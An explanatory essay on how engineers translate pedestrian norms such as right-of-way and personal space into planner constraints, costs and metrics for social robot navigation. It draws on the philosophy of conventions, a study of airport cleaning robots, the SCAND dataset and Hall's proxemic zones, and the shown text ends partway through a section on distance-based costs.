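# Turning right-of-way and personal space into rules a machine can use

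## What is a social norm of movement, and what would a machine-usable version of it be?

People who share a pavement, a corridor or a road follow rules about who goes first, which side to pass on and how close to come to a stranger. Few of these rules are written down, and people who follow them easily may be unable to state them. Delivery robots and self-driving vehicles now use the same spaces, so engineers have tried to turn the rules into something a computer can apply, such as a minimum distance, a score to minimize, a logical formula or a pattern found in recordings of people walking. Roboticists call this work social robot navigation.

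Two early machines in social robot navigation were the museum guides RHINO in Bonn (1997) and MINERVA in Washington (1998), which drove among visitors for weeks and served thousands of tour requests. Their software modelled the visitors as moving obstacles. Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues point out in *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (2023) that this approach avoids collisions well enough but tends to make robots behave in ways that people nearby dislike.

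### A robot, a pushchair and a bus shelter

A delivery robot 0.6 m wide is driving along a pavement. Where a bus shelter narrows the pavement to 1.5 m, the robot meets a parent coming the other way with a pushchair, also 0.6 m wide. They can pass with 0.3 m between them if they keep to the very edges of the pavement on opposite sides. If they spread the spare width evenly, they have 0.1 m between them and 0.1 m on each outer side.

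The measurements are ordinary. Active Travel England's *Introduction to bus stops*, guidance from the government agency for walking and cycling, recommends footways at least 2 m wide on the way to a stop, with pinch points no narrower than 1.5 m. Surrey County Council's *12.7 Bus stop technical specifications* sets a minimum of 1.5 m behind a stop, or 2 m where many people walk. According to I'DGO, a British research group on outdoor design, the Department for Transport accepts 1.5 m of clear footway at a shelter and treats 1 m as the absolute minimum. These two could not pass each other on a 1 m footway.

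The robot has five options:

- pass the pushchair, presumably slowly;
- hug the edge and stop, so that the parent steers past a stationary machine;
- back up to a wider spot and let the pushchair through;
- wait where it is for the parent to move;
- leave the pavement and go round by the road.

Mirsky, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Prevention and Resolution of Conflicts in Social Navigation*, define a conflict as a situation in which the parties will collide unless at least one of them changes direction or speed. If both keep to the middle of the strip, they are in conflict, and any of the five options could end it. The definition depends on what counts as a collision. Mirsky and colleagues ask whether entering someone's personal space counts, or brushing against a leg, and they find that researchers set the threshold differently. One group whose experiments they cite used a separation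 of 1 m or less. By that standard nobody can pass cleanly beside this shelter, but a pass at 0.1 m is fine if only physical contact counts.

### Regularities, conventions, norms and laws

Nearly all walkers shorten their steps on ice, and each would do so alone on an empty street, so this is a mere regularity, not a social norm. Cristina Bicchieri, a philosopher who analyses norms with game theory, gives a parallel case in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006). People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and expect each other to, but that expectation doesn't affect anyone's decision to wear one. The test for this sort of regularity is whether a person would continue if everyone else stopped. A robot has no reason to copy such behaviour for its own sake, so if its wheels grip on ice, it can keep its speed.

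Passing on the right is one solution to what game theorists call a coordination problem. Two people approaching each other in a corridor get through if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left, but they block each other if one keeps right and the other left. If a clear passage scores 1 for each person and a blockage scores 0, there are two stable outcomes, and they are equally good. In his 1969 book *Convention*, the philosopher David Lewis analysed a convention as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still describes his account, with the work that followed it, as arguably the received view.

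The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out Lewis's definition in full. Take a regularity R in the behaviour of a population P in a recurrent situation S. R is a convention if the following hold, and if it is common knowledge in P that they hold (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on):

- everyone conforms to R;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform to R;
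- everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers that all conform to R, provided that at least all but one do;
- everyone would prefer that all conform to some incompatible alternative R′, provided that at least all but one conformed to that.

Lewis later loosened this to allow exceptions. The clause about R′ makes a convention arbitrary. Keeping left would have worked just as well as keeping right, so a robot cannot deduce from widths and speeds which side to take. Someone has to tell it, or it has to learn by watching people. Watching may not be enough either, because on many pavements people haven't settled on a side. In Bicchieri's example, some people keep to the right of the sidewalk because they expect others to, some keep to the left for the same reason, and some do neither.

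Philosophers have disputed nearly every part of Lewis's definition, and one objection bears directly on movement. If a group has a convention about how far apart people stand when they talk, it seems natural to say that people there *should* stand at that distance, yet the definition contains no "should". Lewis anticipated this objection and argued that conventions tend to become norms, since anyone who breaks one acts against both their own preferences and other people's, and will meet with reproach or distrust. Margaret Gilbert replied that tending to become normative is not the same as being normative. Smit (2016), in *An alternative to the Lewisian view of conventions*, disagrees with Lewis on a different point. He takes conventions to be rules that serve a goal by coordinating behaviour, whereas Lewis takes them to be regularities. I think this difference matters somewhat in practice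 for any machine, because measurements can establish a regularity, but a rule also has to cover cases that nobody has yet recorded.

Here, a social norm is a rule of behaviour that people follow because they believe others follow it and expect them to. One example is the rule against pushing into a narrow gap when someone is already coming through it. Each walker would save a few seconds by breaking this rule, so their interests conflict, unlike when they choose whether to keep left or right. Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for such situations, which game theorists call mixed-motive games. On her definition, a rule R for situations of type S is a social norm in a population P if enough members of P know that R exists and applies to S, and prefer to conform to it provided they believe that enough others conform (empirical expectations) and that enough others expect them to conform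 (normative expectations). Some people also need to believe that the others may punish or reward them. Someone who waits at the gap at home may therefore stop waiting after a week in a city where nobody else does, even though their character hasn't changed.

Personal space, the area around a person that others cannot enter without causing discomfort unless the situation excuses it, is also a social norm, although it looks like a convention. Bicchieri observes that people resent a trespasser and read the trespass as hostile, which is how they react to a broken norm. The boundary varies between cultures, and the anthropologist Edward Hall assigned distances to it. Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood offer a rival account of norms, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), in which the defining feature of a norm is that people hold each other accountable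 under it. On that account, it is unclear whom a parent holds accountable by glaring at a robot.

Laws differ from all of these in their origin. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Bicchieri (2014) describes a legal norm as an explicit, mandatory rule that the state establishes, with stated conditions, stated subjects and formal sanctions. The duty to stop at a red light is an example, and its conditions are already close to something a computer can check. She also distinguishes moral norms, because people's allegiance to them does not depend on what others do. For example, running into a pushchair would still be wrong if everyone else did it.

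One rule can be a convention, a law and a social norm at once. Driving on the right is a convention because driving on the left would work just as well. It is also a law, and it is a social norm because drivers who ignore it endanger other people, who blame them for it. Right-of-way, the priority of one party over another where their paths meet, comes from statute in some places and from custom in others.

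A robot cannot follow a norm in Bicchieri's sense, because it has no preference for conforming and no stake in anyone's good opinion. It can only behave as the norm requires. To make it do so, an engineer has to supply a way to recognise situations of type S, a statement of what the rule R requires in them, and a choice of the population P whose rule it is. A machine-usable version of a norm is a procedure that contains all three, though engineers often leave the choice of P unstated.

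### How a planner chooses a trajectory

The planner is the part of a robot's software that chooses its next movements. It chooses a trajectory, which is a path together with the time at which the robot reaches each point on it. Two trajectories can follow the same path past a bus shelter and still differ, because in one of them the robot waits for four seconds halfway.

Designs vary, but a common one runs in a loop. From its cameras and laser scanners the robot estimates where it is and where the walls and people are. It predicts where the people will be over the next few seconds. The planner then generates candidate trajectories, discards those that break a fixed condition, gives each of the rest a score, and starts on the one with the lowest. A moment later it does the whole thing again with fresh data. In symbols, it looks for the trajectory τ that minimises

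J(τ) = w₁c₁(τ) + w₂c₂(τ) + … + wₙcₙ(τ), subject to gₖ(τ) ≤ 0 for every k.

Each c measures something undesirable, such as delay or closeness to a person, and each weight w sets how much it counts. No permitted trajectory may break the conditions g. In simple planners, the prediction step assumes that people will carry on regardless of what the robot does. Mavrogiannis and colleagues attribute the familiar problem of a robot and a person repeatedly dodging to the same side to this assumption.

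A norm can enter this scheme as a hard constraint, one of the conditions g. If the engineer writes "never come within 0.5 m of a person or a pushchair", the robot cannot pass beside the shelter, even if the parent waves it on. Taken literally, the constraint also rules out keeping to the edge and stopping, since the pushchair would have to come within 0.3 m of the stationary robot. Hard constraints suit rules that hold whatever anyone else does, such as the one against running into people, but they work badly for norms that people make exceptions to.

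The alternative is to penalize closeness, so that the planner can trade it against other aims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each second of delay adds 1 penalty point and each 0.1 m of clearance short of 0.5 m adds k points. Backing up takes 12 seconds, so it adds 12 points. Passing at 0.3 m causes no delay but falls 0.2 m short, so it adds 2k. The robot passes if k is below 6 and backs up if k is above 6. With the more realistic clearance of 0.1 m, passing adds 4k and the threshold drops to 3. The planner will reach a decision either way, but k now expresses the whole norm, and the arithmetic doesn't determine how many seconds of delay the robot should accept to give a stranger another 0.1 m of space.

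Instead of writing the norm down, engineers can have the machine learn it from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person moving or steering a robot. The machine may learn a policy, a function that takes in what the robot senses and returns its next movement, or it may learn a set of costs. Inverse reinforcement learning infers costs under which the recorded movements would have been good choices. Mavrogiannis and colleagues describe several projects that fed such learned costs into a conventional planner as a costmap, a grid in which each cell has a cost for driving through it. So the same robot often uses both learning from demonstrations and planning with costs.

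Many norms prohibit something, and these are hard to identify from recordings because the prohibited act does not occur where people obey them. Bicchieri's example is the rule against staring at someone you pass. To tell whether a norm forbids staring or people just have no wish to stare, an observer who never sees it has to find out what people believe and expect. Similarly, if no pedestrian in a set of recordings passes a pushchair at 0.1 m, there may be a norm against it, or the pavements may all have been 3 m wide.

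### Three tests of a formalisation

A formalised norm can run without errors and still be the wrong rule. It succeeds if its outputs match the judgments of competent people, it uses only information the robot's sensors can supply, and it produces a result in time for the robot to act.

Competent people, here, are those who know the local norms well enough to live by them. A rule should match their verdicts, but much of the field has lacked the means to check whether it does. Karwowski, Szynkiewicz and Niewiadomska-Szynkiewicz (2024), in *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation*, complain that earlier surveys leave goals such as comfort, politeness and naturalness "loosely defined", which makes it hard to gauge whether a robot complies. They propose deriving requirements from studies in which people report how they experience a robot moving around them. That helps, but the wording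 of the question matters. Bicchieri describes norms that most people privately dislike and nearly everyone obeys, each supposing that the others approve. People may therefore answer differently when asked what they would prefer the robot to do than when asked what others on this street expect of it. On her account, the second question is the one about the norm. The choice of test cases also matters, because almost any rule will match people's verdicts on an empty pavement 4 m wide.

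Restricting the rules to sensor data excludes many that people would readily endorse. "Whoever would find it harder to move should have priority" is a sensible principle for the bus shelter. A laser scanner can measure the 1.5 m, the pushchair and the distance to the wider pavement, but not whether the parent is late, whether the pushchair has a stiff wheel, or whether the parent has assumed that the robot will give way. Simulations can hide this difficulty because, as Mirsky and colleagues note, many of them give the robot complete and accurate knowledge of the scene, which a real robot may have no way of getting. A formalisation that succeeds in simulation may therefore be unusable on the street.

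People set a demanding standard for how quickly a robot should apply a norm. Bicchieri thinks that norms usually come to mind without deliberation, and that a person matches the present situation to remembered ones, probably in a split second, and acts on the rule that goes with them. If a robot first detects the pushchair 10 m away and they approach each other at a combined 2 m/s, the robot has five seconds before contact and needs some of them for braking. With a slow method, it may get an excellent answer too late. Engineers commonly have the robot stop when it has no answer, which is harmless in an open square. But a robot that stops in the middle of the strip beside the shelter leaves 0.45 m on either side, which is too narrow for the pushchair because it needs 0.6 m.

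## How does motion that people accept differ from motion that merely avoids collisions?

Motion is feasible if the machine can carry it out without a collision, and acceptable if the people affected, or competent judges of the local norms, regard it as appropriate. Suppose a parent and a small child are walking 2 m apart along a pavement, and a delivery robot 0.6 m wide comes up behind them. Driving between them is feasible, since the robot would have 0.7 m to spare on each side, but it is not acceptable, because most parents would mind a robot separating them from their child.

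Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), in *Walking with Robots*, cite the sociologists Ryave and Schenkein, who observed that pedestrians avoid passing through a group that is walking together. Two people some distance apart can still count as a group if onlookers recognise them as parent and child. A planner that represents people only as separate moving discs cannot represent that relationship.

A planner that only avoids collisions can also reject motion that people would accept. For example, a queue might stretch across a corridor with 0.5 m between one person and the next. Someone who needs to get past walks up slowly, and the queue opens. A robot could do the same, and *Rethinking Social Robot Navigation* (Raj, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the right behaviour at a waiting line. But a planner that treats each person as an independent obstacle compares the 0.5 m gap with the 0.6 m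 the robot needs and discards every trajectory through the queue. The crossing is feasible because people would move before the robot touched them, but the planner's forecast leaves out their response.

### Why a cautious planner freezes

The same omission can bring a robot to a complete stop. Let x(t) be the robot's position at time t on a candidate trajectory τ, and let pᵢ(t) be the predicted position of person i. A simple planner keeps only the trajectories for which

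‖x(t) − pᵢ(t)‖ ≥ r + m(t) for every person i and every time t,

where r is the distance at which the two bodies would touch and m(t) is a margin for errors in the prediction. The margin has to grow with t, because people are harder to predict three seconds ahead than one.

In an example with invented numbers, two people have 1.5 m of clear space between them, and the margin the robot must keep from each person grows by 0.2 m for each second of prediction. The robot needs 0.6 m for itself plus a margin on each side, or 0.6 + 0.4t metres after t seconds, so the planner treats the gap as open only if the robot can reach it within 2.25 seconds. If every gap in the crowd is like this one and further away than that, the planner discards all the trajectories that lead forward, and the robot stands still. When the planner repeats the calculation with fresh data a moment later, it gets much the same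 answer because the robot is no closer. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, which Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described in 2010.

Better forecasts would shrink m(t), but they would not get the robot past the queue in the corridor. Nobody in the queue is moving, so a perfect forecast of what they would do without the robot gives m(t) = 0 and still leaves a 0.5 m gap for a machine that needs 0.6 m. This happens because pᵢ(t) does not depend on τ. If the engineer replaces it with pᵢ(t | τ), the position person i would take if the robot followed τ, the forecast shows the gap widening when the robot approaches slowly, as it would in the corridor. It is still hard to decide how far a robot may count on people to move, because they are forming expectations about the robot at the same time.

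A simple planner with a small margin risks hitting someone who turns unexpectedly, and one with a large margin freezes sooner. Raj and colleagues conclude that no amount of tuning makes such a system both safe and efficient in difficult social situations. Another remedy is for the robot to ask for room. *Look Further* (Shiba, Obata and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Kamezaki and colleagues in which a blocked robot prompted a person to move out of its way, and people reacted to it better than to the alternatives.

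### Cleaning robots at an airport

Brown and colleagues filmed commercial robots that mostly avoided collisions but still got in people's way. They followed two floor-cleaning machines, one chest-high and one hip-high, through three public areas of a large European airport and collected six hours of video. They picked forty incidents and transcribed 22 clips, each ten seconds to a minute long, movement by movement. They attribute the trouble to the robots' failure to take into account where other people were going, who was with whom, and what people were using a place for.

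The halting problem is one example of trouble over where people were going. A robot stops, and nobody can tell whether it is giving way. In one clip, a robot stopped in front of a mother and child and set off again just as they walked round it, and the mother had to pull the child along to get clear.

The clearest case of a robot failing to detect who was with whom comes from a café. Three people were standing in line when the larger robot turned toward the small gap between the first and the second. The man at the front stepped forward and the two women behind him moved back. The robot stopped in front of the gap and wiggled slightly left and right while all three stared at it. After a second or two, the second person widened the gap further. The robot's steering wheel spun all the way to the right, then all the way to the left. The robot then turned left and drove round the far side of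 the queue, where the third person had to get out of its way.

The queue parted, as a planner with a forecast of the form pᵢ(t | τ) would have predicted, but the robot still did not go through. The video doesn't show whether the wider gap was still too narrow for the robot's safety margin or whether something else stopped it. Brown and colleagues are more interested in why the robot went there at all. They count the attempt as a blunder because only the café counter was behind the gap, and the robot had nowhere to go once it was through. Raj and colleagues recommend edging through a waiting line, but in their case the robot has to reach the other side. Even if the two manoeuvres had identical clearances and speeds, people would accept the second and resent the first because of what lay beyond the queue.

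Outside a toilet, the robot failed to account for how people were using the space. Travellers stood with their luggage, waiting for companions, while the robot cleaned back and forth about a metre from the doors. It steered between a couple and the bags at their feet, and they had to snatch the bags out of its path. Then it stopped directly in front of the toilet door. A person can tell from the doors why everyone is standing there and where they will walk next, but the robot treated the area as floor that was briefly empty.

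Brown and colleagues argue that the robots were not good enough, even though they mostly avoided collisions, caused only short delays, and were considered a success by the airport. Their reasons are that small frustrations add up, that there will be more robots, and that the cleaning staff were doing a good deal of unnoticed work to keep the machines out of trouble. At one gate, a supervisor had to drive a robot away by hand after passengers leaving a plane surrounded it. The evidence for the staff's work is fairly direct, since the researchers accompanied the cleaners and interviewed some of them. The evidence for the passengers' frustration is thinner, because the researchers infer it from stares, sidesteps and hurried movements. They also chose revealing clips from two robots in one airport, so the study shows that these troubles occur and how they unfold, but not how often.

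Brown and colleagues propose three concepts for designers. "Sequentiality of movement" means that each movement responds to the one before it and prompts the next, so a robot waiting for a lift should stand where people can see that it is waiting. "Membership categorization" means recognising people as a family, a queue or staff at work, and expecting them to do what such people usually do. "Scenic intelligibility" means that people use a place to understand the activity in it, and the activity to understand the place. For example, seeing toilet doors nearby helps them understand why someone is waiting. The concepts describe what a rule would have to take into account, but Brown and colleagues leave it to others to turn them into software. The second and third look hard to capture in rules based only on distance.

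### Matching the path of a human driver

One way to test whether a robot's motion is acceptable is to compare its path with the one a considerate person would have steered. *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)* (Karnan, Nair and colleagues, 2022) provides recordings of such steering from the campus of the University of Texas at Austin. Four people, two of whom co-wrote the paper, used a joystick to drive a wheeled Jackal and a four-legged Spot along busy pavements, across roads and through buildings, walking about 2 m behind the robot. They drove during peak hours and on two football game days, and recorded 138 trajectories covering 25 miles and 8.7 hours. Labels mark the social situations in each trajectory. The pavement label appears 57 times, but the label for crossing a stationary queue appears only six times.

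Raj and colleagues used these recordings in 2023 to define social compliance. At a given moment in a recording, they gave a planner a goal 10 m further along the route that the human driver took, and had it plan a path. They called the planned path compliant if its Hausdorff distance from the driver's path was below a small threshold. For paths A and B this distance is

d(A, B) = max { h(A, B), h(B, A) },

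where h(A, B) is the result of measuring from every point of A to the nearest point of B and keeping the largest value. If the planner's path bulges 1.4 m away from the driver's at one place and follows it exactly everywhere else, d is 1.4 m.

The researchers tested four planners with default settings. Three took account of people, for instance by adding a penalty around anyone the robot detected. The fourth, move_base, is a standard program that finds a short path round obstacles and has no social rules. With a match defined as staying within 1 m of the human driver's path, move_base did best, matching in over 80% of scenes. In roughly 5% of scenes the planners strayed by more than 3 m. The researchers inspected fifty of these scenes and found that many required reasoning that planners of this kind don't do, such as expecting a queue to make room.

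Raj and colleagues also trained a neural network on the recordings by behaviour cloning, which means training it to reproduce the driver's actions from the robot's sensor readings. On unseen parts of the same dataset, the network matched the drivers better than move_base did. On new scenes the team staged in a laboratory, the network's performance fell sharply, while move_base's stayed the same. They therefore built a hybrid, in which a classifier switches control to the network when it predicts that move_base is about to go wrong.

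Then they asked people. For each situation, ten people met the robot fifteen times, five times per method, and after each run rated statements such as "It was clear what the robot wanted to do". Higher average scores are better:

| Robot and situation | move_base | Behaviour cloning | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackal, head-on | 2.66 | 3.63 | 4.04 |
| Jackal, intersection | 3.98 | 2.49 | 4.06 |
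| Jackal, doorway | 4.08 | 2.84 | 3.89 |
| Spot, head-on | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.70 |
| Spot, intersection | 2.72 | 3.13 | 3.48 |
| Spot, doorway | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.82 |

The hybrid came first in four rows and close behind move_base in the other two. The 2.66 matters more here because it belongs to the planner that had matched human drivers in over 80% of recorded scenes. When that planner drove a Jackal straight towards a person, it passed very close to them.

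The path match was weak evidence that people would accept the motion. Hausdorff distance compares the shapes of two paths but ignores timing, so a robot that creeps past someone gets the same score as one that rushes past on the same line. The 1 m threshold is also coarse where norms matter most. Beside the bus shelter, the pavement narrows to 1.5 m, so the centre of a robot 0.6 m wide must be between 0.3 m and 1.2 m from the edge. Any two lines along that strip are at most 0.9 m apart, so they all count as compliant, including one that hits the pushchair.

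The measure can also penalise good behaviour, because it treats one demonstration as the only right answer. If the driver went round a lamp post on the left and the planner goes round on the right, their paths may be well over a metre apart and equally polite. Raj and colleagues concede in a footnote that a demonstration may not be the only compliant behaviour. Karnan and colleagues had already found evidence of this. They trained a classifier on ten-second stretches of driving along one campus road by two drivers, both of whom were supposed to be driving considerately. It identified the driver correctly 74.48% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

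There are two more reasons for caution about the 80%. The people in a recording were responding to the robot as a human drove it, and they cannot respond to a planner run on the recording afterwards. The percentage also depends partly on how uneventful the 8.7 hours were, since an empty pavement tests a planner very little. Chhetri, Torrejón and colleagues (2025), in *A short methodological review on social robot navigation benchmarking*, disregard comparisons with a manually driven robot because the result depends on the driver's skill.

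A later experiment by Shiba and colleagues illustrates the weakness of path matching. In it, 42 employees of a Toyota company walked towards a delivery robot in a mock apartment corridor 1.6 m wide. In three conditions the robot drove along the same line near the left wall, and either kept its speed, slowed down within 1.2 m of the person, or stopped at that distance. In the fourth it drove down the middle and moved over to the left when the person was 8 m away. Participants rated this early move safer and smoother than the other three behaviours, and more polite than keeping speed or slowing down. Once it had moved over, the robot was only 0.2 m nearer the wall than in the other conditions. Path matching with a 1 m threshold would have counted all four behaviours as the same path.

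The extra 0.2 m complicates the result, because participants may have liked the additional room as well as the early reaction. A pilot study with ten people suggests that the visible reaction mattered. Some felt anxious when the robot kept to the side from the start, because they couldn't tell whether it might suddenly change position. Moving over at 6 m felt uncomfortably close, and moving over at 10 m confused some people. In the main study, the robot's early move did not make anyone walk measurably faster, so the benefit would not have shown up in a measure of efficiency. At blind corners, where the robot could not see people from far away, no behaviour was clearly preferable.

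### Principles and metrics

If a single recorded path won't do as the standard, researchers need some other account of what they are measuring. Francis, Pérez-D’Arpino and colleagues, in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, published in 2025, offer one that grew out of a symposium of researchers in the field. They define a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its goals while adjusting its behaviour so that the experience of those around it does not get worse, or even improves. Eight principles fill this out:

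- safety: do not harm people, other robots or the surroundings;
- comfort: do not cause annoyance or stress;
- legibility: move so that others can tell what the robot is about to do;
- politeness: be considerate, in movement and in signals such as "excuse me";
- social competency: follow the local norms and conventions;
- understanding other agents: predict what others will do and accommodate it;
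- proactivity: take the initiative to prevent or break a deadlock;
- contextual appropriateness: behave in a way that fits the situation.

Francis and colleagues suggest treating the first seven as objectives that the robot optimises alongside its main task, with the context deciding how much each one counts. In the notation of a planner's score, the weights become functions of the context κ:

J(τ, κ) = c₀(τ) + w₁(κ)c₁(τ) + … + w₇(κ)c₇(τ),

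where c₀ is the cost of doing the main task badly. Their example is a hospital robot that is bringing an emergency drug to a doctor, for which politeness matters less than arriving. Someone it brushes past may be annoyed, yet anyone who knows hospitals would approve, so the people affected and the competent judges can disagree about the same movement. Safety fits the scheme less comfortably, since the rule against running into people works better as a hard constraint. Most of the difficulty now lies in the functions wᵢ(κ), and Francis and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to define a context precisely enough for a robot to identify it.

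The principles also differ in how researchers can measure them. A robot can log collisions and damage, but politeness often needs a human judge. Comfort is by definition a human reaction, so it matters whom researchers ask. Participants at the symposium reported that people new to robots forgave fewer errors than robot researchers did, and that the staff who looked after the robots every day forgave the most. These reports are anecdotal, though Francis and colleagues note that they agree with published studies on familiarity. Employees at a robotics company may therefore judge a robot more leniently than the public will.

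Most evaluations don't ask people whether they accept the robot's motion. Chhetri and colleagues searched a database of engineering papers for work on social navigation from January 2020 to July 2025. They found 130 papers and analysed the 85 that proposed a navigation algorithm. Only 16 of the 85 included a survey of people who had met the robot, and six of those compared the proposed algorithm with someone else's. Of the 85, 38 used no social metric. Of the 69 papers with any metrics, 36 gave no reason for choosing them.

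The most common social metrics were the smallest distance between the robot and a person, the share of the trajectory that respects personal space, a cost for entering that space, and the estimated risk of collision. A robot can score well on all of them and people can still dislike it. If the parent and child in the earlier example keep to one side of the 4 m pavement, they and the 2 m gap between them take up about 2.8 m, which leaves 1.2 m free. A robot that goes round them through that space might keep 0.15 m from the kerb and 0.45 m from the parent. One that drives between them keeps 0.7 m from both. With personal space set at 0.5 m, the robot that cuts through gets a perfect score, while the considerate one loses marks for coming too close. Going round is also longer and slower, so the robot that cuts through also scores better on the usual non-social metrics of path length and travel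 time.

A robot that stands still causes few collisions and may respect everyone's personal space, so only a metric such as task success or travel time will show that anything is wrong. Even those metrics would not detect a robot passing between a traveller and a suitcase at an airport. Nor would a metric that measures distance to people, because it gives no weight to the space between a person and their luggage.

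### Detecting disapproval

A robot might do better if it could tell, during an encounter, that someone finds its behaviour inappropriate. *Perceived Appropriateness* (Zhou, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes a dataset built for this purpose. Thirty participants each had eight encounters with a 0.67 m wide robot while walking 7.5 m along a taped path 1.2 m wide. Zhou chose a narrow path because earlier trials, including field observations of how people yield to a robot, had shown that people react in more varied ways in narrow spaces.

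A trained operator steered the robot by hand, imitating autonomous driving. In different runs it blocked the participant's way, swerved towards them, narrowed their path, stopped suddenly or sped up, and in one run it stayed still for comparison. Participants then watched recordings of their own encounters in two-second clips and rated the robot's behaviour in each clip from −3 (completely inappropriate) to 3 (completely appropriate). They also reported how pleasant or unpleasant they had felt, how calm or excited they had been, and how much attention they had paid. This produced 922 rated clips, each with measurements of how the person and the robot moved.

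Zhou then trained standard machine-learning models to predict the appropriateness rating. The models were 63% accurate with movement alone, 68% with an algorithm's estimates of emotion and attention added, and 79% with the participants' own reports of emotion and attention. A robot in a corridor has no access to those reports, so 68% is the more relevant figure for now, although even that relied on a camera placed at the end of the path for a clear view. The 79% may also somewhat overstate the value of the emotional cues, because the same person reported their emotions and rated the behaviour for each two-second clip, and people tend to keep such answers consistent.

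At 68% accuracy, a robot would misjudge about one clip in three, so its response to a suspected mistake matters. Zhou studied this separately by asking people how a robot should correct itself in a narrow space. They strongly preferred that it move aside and stop, whatever it had done wrong. Studies of errors by robots that don't move among people had found different preferences, and Zhou attributes the contrast to people's greater concern for safety around a moving machine. Moving aside and stopping after any mistake is convenient for engineers because the robot needn't identify which mistake it made, and a false alarm causes only a short delay.

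## Can personal space be written as a distance?

Engineers who want a robot to respect personal space usually begin with four zones that the anthropologist Edward Hall described in the 1960s. Hall (1966), in *The Hidden Dimension*, coined the word "proxemics" for the study of how people use the space between them, and he found the zones partly by ear. George Trager, a linguist, stood still while Hall talked to him from different distances. Whenever both men agreed that Hall's voice had shifted, they measured the distance and noted down a description. This gave them eight distances. After watching people in social situations, Hall decided that four were enough, each with a close and a far phase:

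| Zone | Close phase | Far phase | What people can sense or do there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate | contact to 6 inches (0–0.15 m) | 6–18 inches (0.15–0.46 m) | feel warmth and breath; the other face looks distorted |
| Personal | 1.5–2.5 feet (0.46–0.76 m) | 2.5–4 feet (0.76–1.22 m) | grasp the other person, or touch fingers with arms outstretched |
| Social | 4–7 feet (1.22–2.13 m) | 7–12 feet (2.13–3.66 m) | do impersonal business; nobody expects to touch |
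| Public | 12–25 feet (3.66–7.62 m) | 25 feet or more (7.62 m or more) | take evasive action if threatened; fine detail disappears |

Hall compiled these descriptions by observing and interviewing healthy middle-class adults, most of them from the north-eastern seaboard of the United States and many in business or the professions. He called the result "only a first approximation" and warned that it did not represent human behaviour, or even American behaviour, in general. He also noted that people move closer when it is noisy or dim, or when they are angry.

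A robot designer has two more reasons to be careful with Hall's distances. They mostly concern people who are talking or dealing with each other, whereas a delivery robot mostly passes people who aren't dealing with it. Someone can also intrude without coming close. As a student in Colorado, Hall stood on the doorstep of a converted carriage house, talking quietly to a woman who lived upstairs. A Prussian artist, 50 or 60 feet away in his ground-floor studio, broke off his own conversation, crossed the room and shouted at Hall for entering without a greeting. Hall was still outside by American rules, but by the artist's rules he had intruded as soon as he could see in.

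### How much people differ

Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues (2017), in *Preferred Interpersonal Distances*, showed 8,943 people at 53 sites in 42 countries a drawing of two figures at the ends of a scale from 0 to 220 cm. Participants imagined being one figure and marked how near the other could come before a conversation became uncomfortable. They marked one distance for a stranger, one for an acquaintance and one for someone close to them. For strangers, national averages ranged from about 80 cm in Argentina to about 140 cm in Romania, with England at about 1 m, according to Jarrett (2017), in *You’re in my space! How preferred interpersonal distance varies across the world*.

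The paper also gives worldwide averages of 135.1 cm for strangers, 91.7 cm for acquaintances and 31.9 cm for close relations, but an engineer shouldn't copy them. They match the intercepts of the paper's statistical models, the values predicted when every other variable is zero, which can be far from the ordinary mean. Jarrett puts the smallest national average for a close relation at about 40 cm, in Norway, so 31.9 cm cannot be the mean across countries.

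Differences within a country can be as large as those between countries. *Do Islanders Have a More Reactive Behavioral Immune System?* reports a mean distance of 109 cm for strangers among the 614 Croatian participants, with a standard deviation of 29 cm. One standard deviation either side of that mean runs from 80 to 138 cm, almost the whole span from Argentina to Romania. A robot with the right national setting would still keep the wrong distance from many people.

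Sorokowska and colleagues looked for causes of differences in preferred distance and found small effects. In their model, people in a country that is 10 °C warmer on average want strangers about 8 cm closer, and women want about 4 cm more room than men. The researchers acknowledge that they measured preferences and that behaviour may differ. They also asked about conversation, so the study provides little evidence about how much room someone wants when a stranger, or a machine, walks past.

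### A fixed radius

The simplest way to encode personal space is a hard constraint that keeps the robot's centre at least a fixed distance R from every person's centre. A natural choice is R = 1.2 m, the outer edge of Hall's personal zone. Karwowski and colleagues note that robotics researchers usually count it as a violation when a robot that is only passing enters this zone. People do not apply this rule to each other. In one study that Karwowski and colleagues cite, people passed each other at an average distance of 0.57 to 0.76 m, depending on their relative speed.

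The constraint can be impossible to satisfy in a small space such as a lift. Suppose a passenger stands in the middle of a cabin 1.6 m square. A robot 0.6 m wide that squeezes into a corner still has its centre only 0.71 m from the passenger's, so no position in the cabin satisfies the constraint. If the robot is already inside when the passenger steps in, every trajectory breaks the constraint, including staying still, and what the robot does depends on whatever the engineer wrote for that emergency.

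People in a full lift stand closer together than Hall's distances without breaking the norm. Hall says they stand as still as they can, keep their hands at their sides or on the rail, and avoid looking at anyone for more than a glance. Their stillness and averted eyes show the lack of involvement that distance would normally show. A robot could at least copy the stillness, but it would need a rule for that besides the value of R.

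At the bus shelter, the centres of the robot and the pushchair can be at most 0.9 m apart, so a 1.2 m radius also forbids the pass. Cutting R to 0.5 m would permit both the pass and the lift. But a robot with a half-width of 0.3 m and a person with a half-width of 0.2 m touch when their centres are 0.5 m apart, so the constraint would let the robot brush against people even in an otherwise empty square.

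### A cost that fades with distance

Engineers can avoid the dead end in the lift by charging for closeness instead of forbidding it. A common choice is a Gaussian, the bell-shaped curve from statistics, centred on the person:

c(d) = A exp(−d² / 2σ²),

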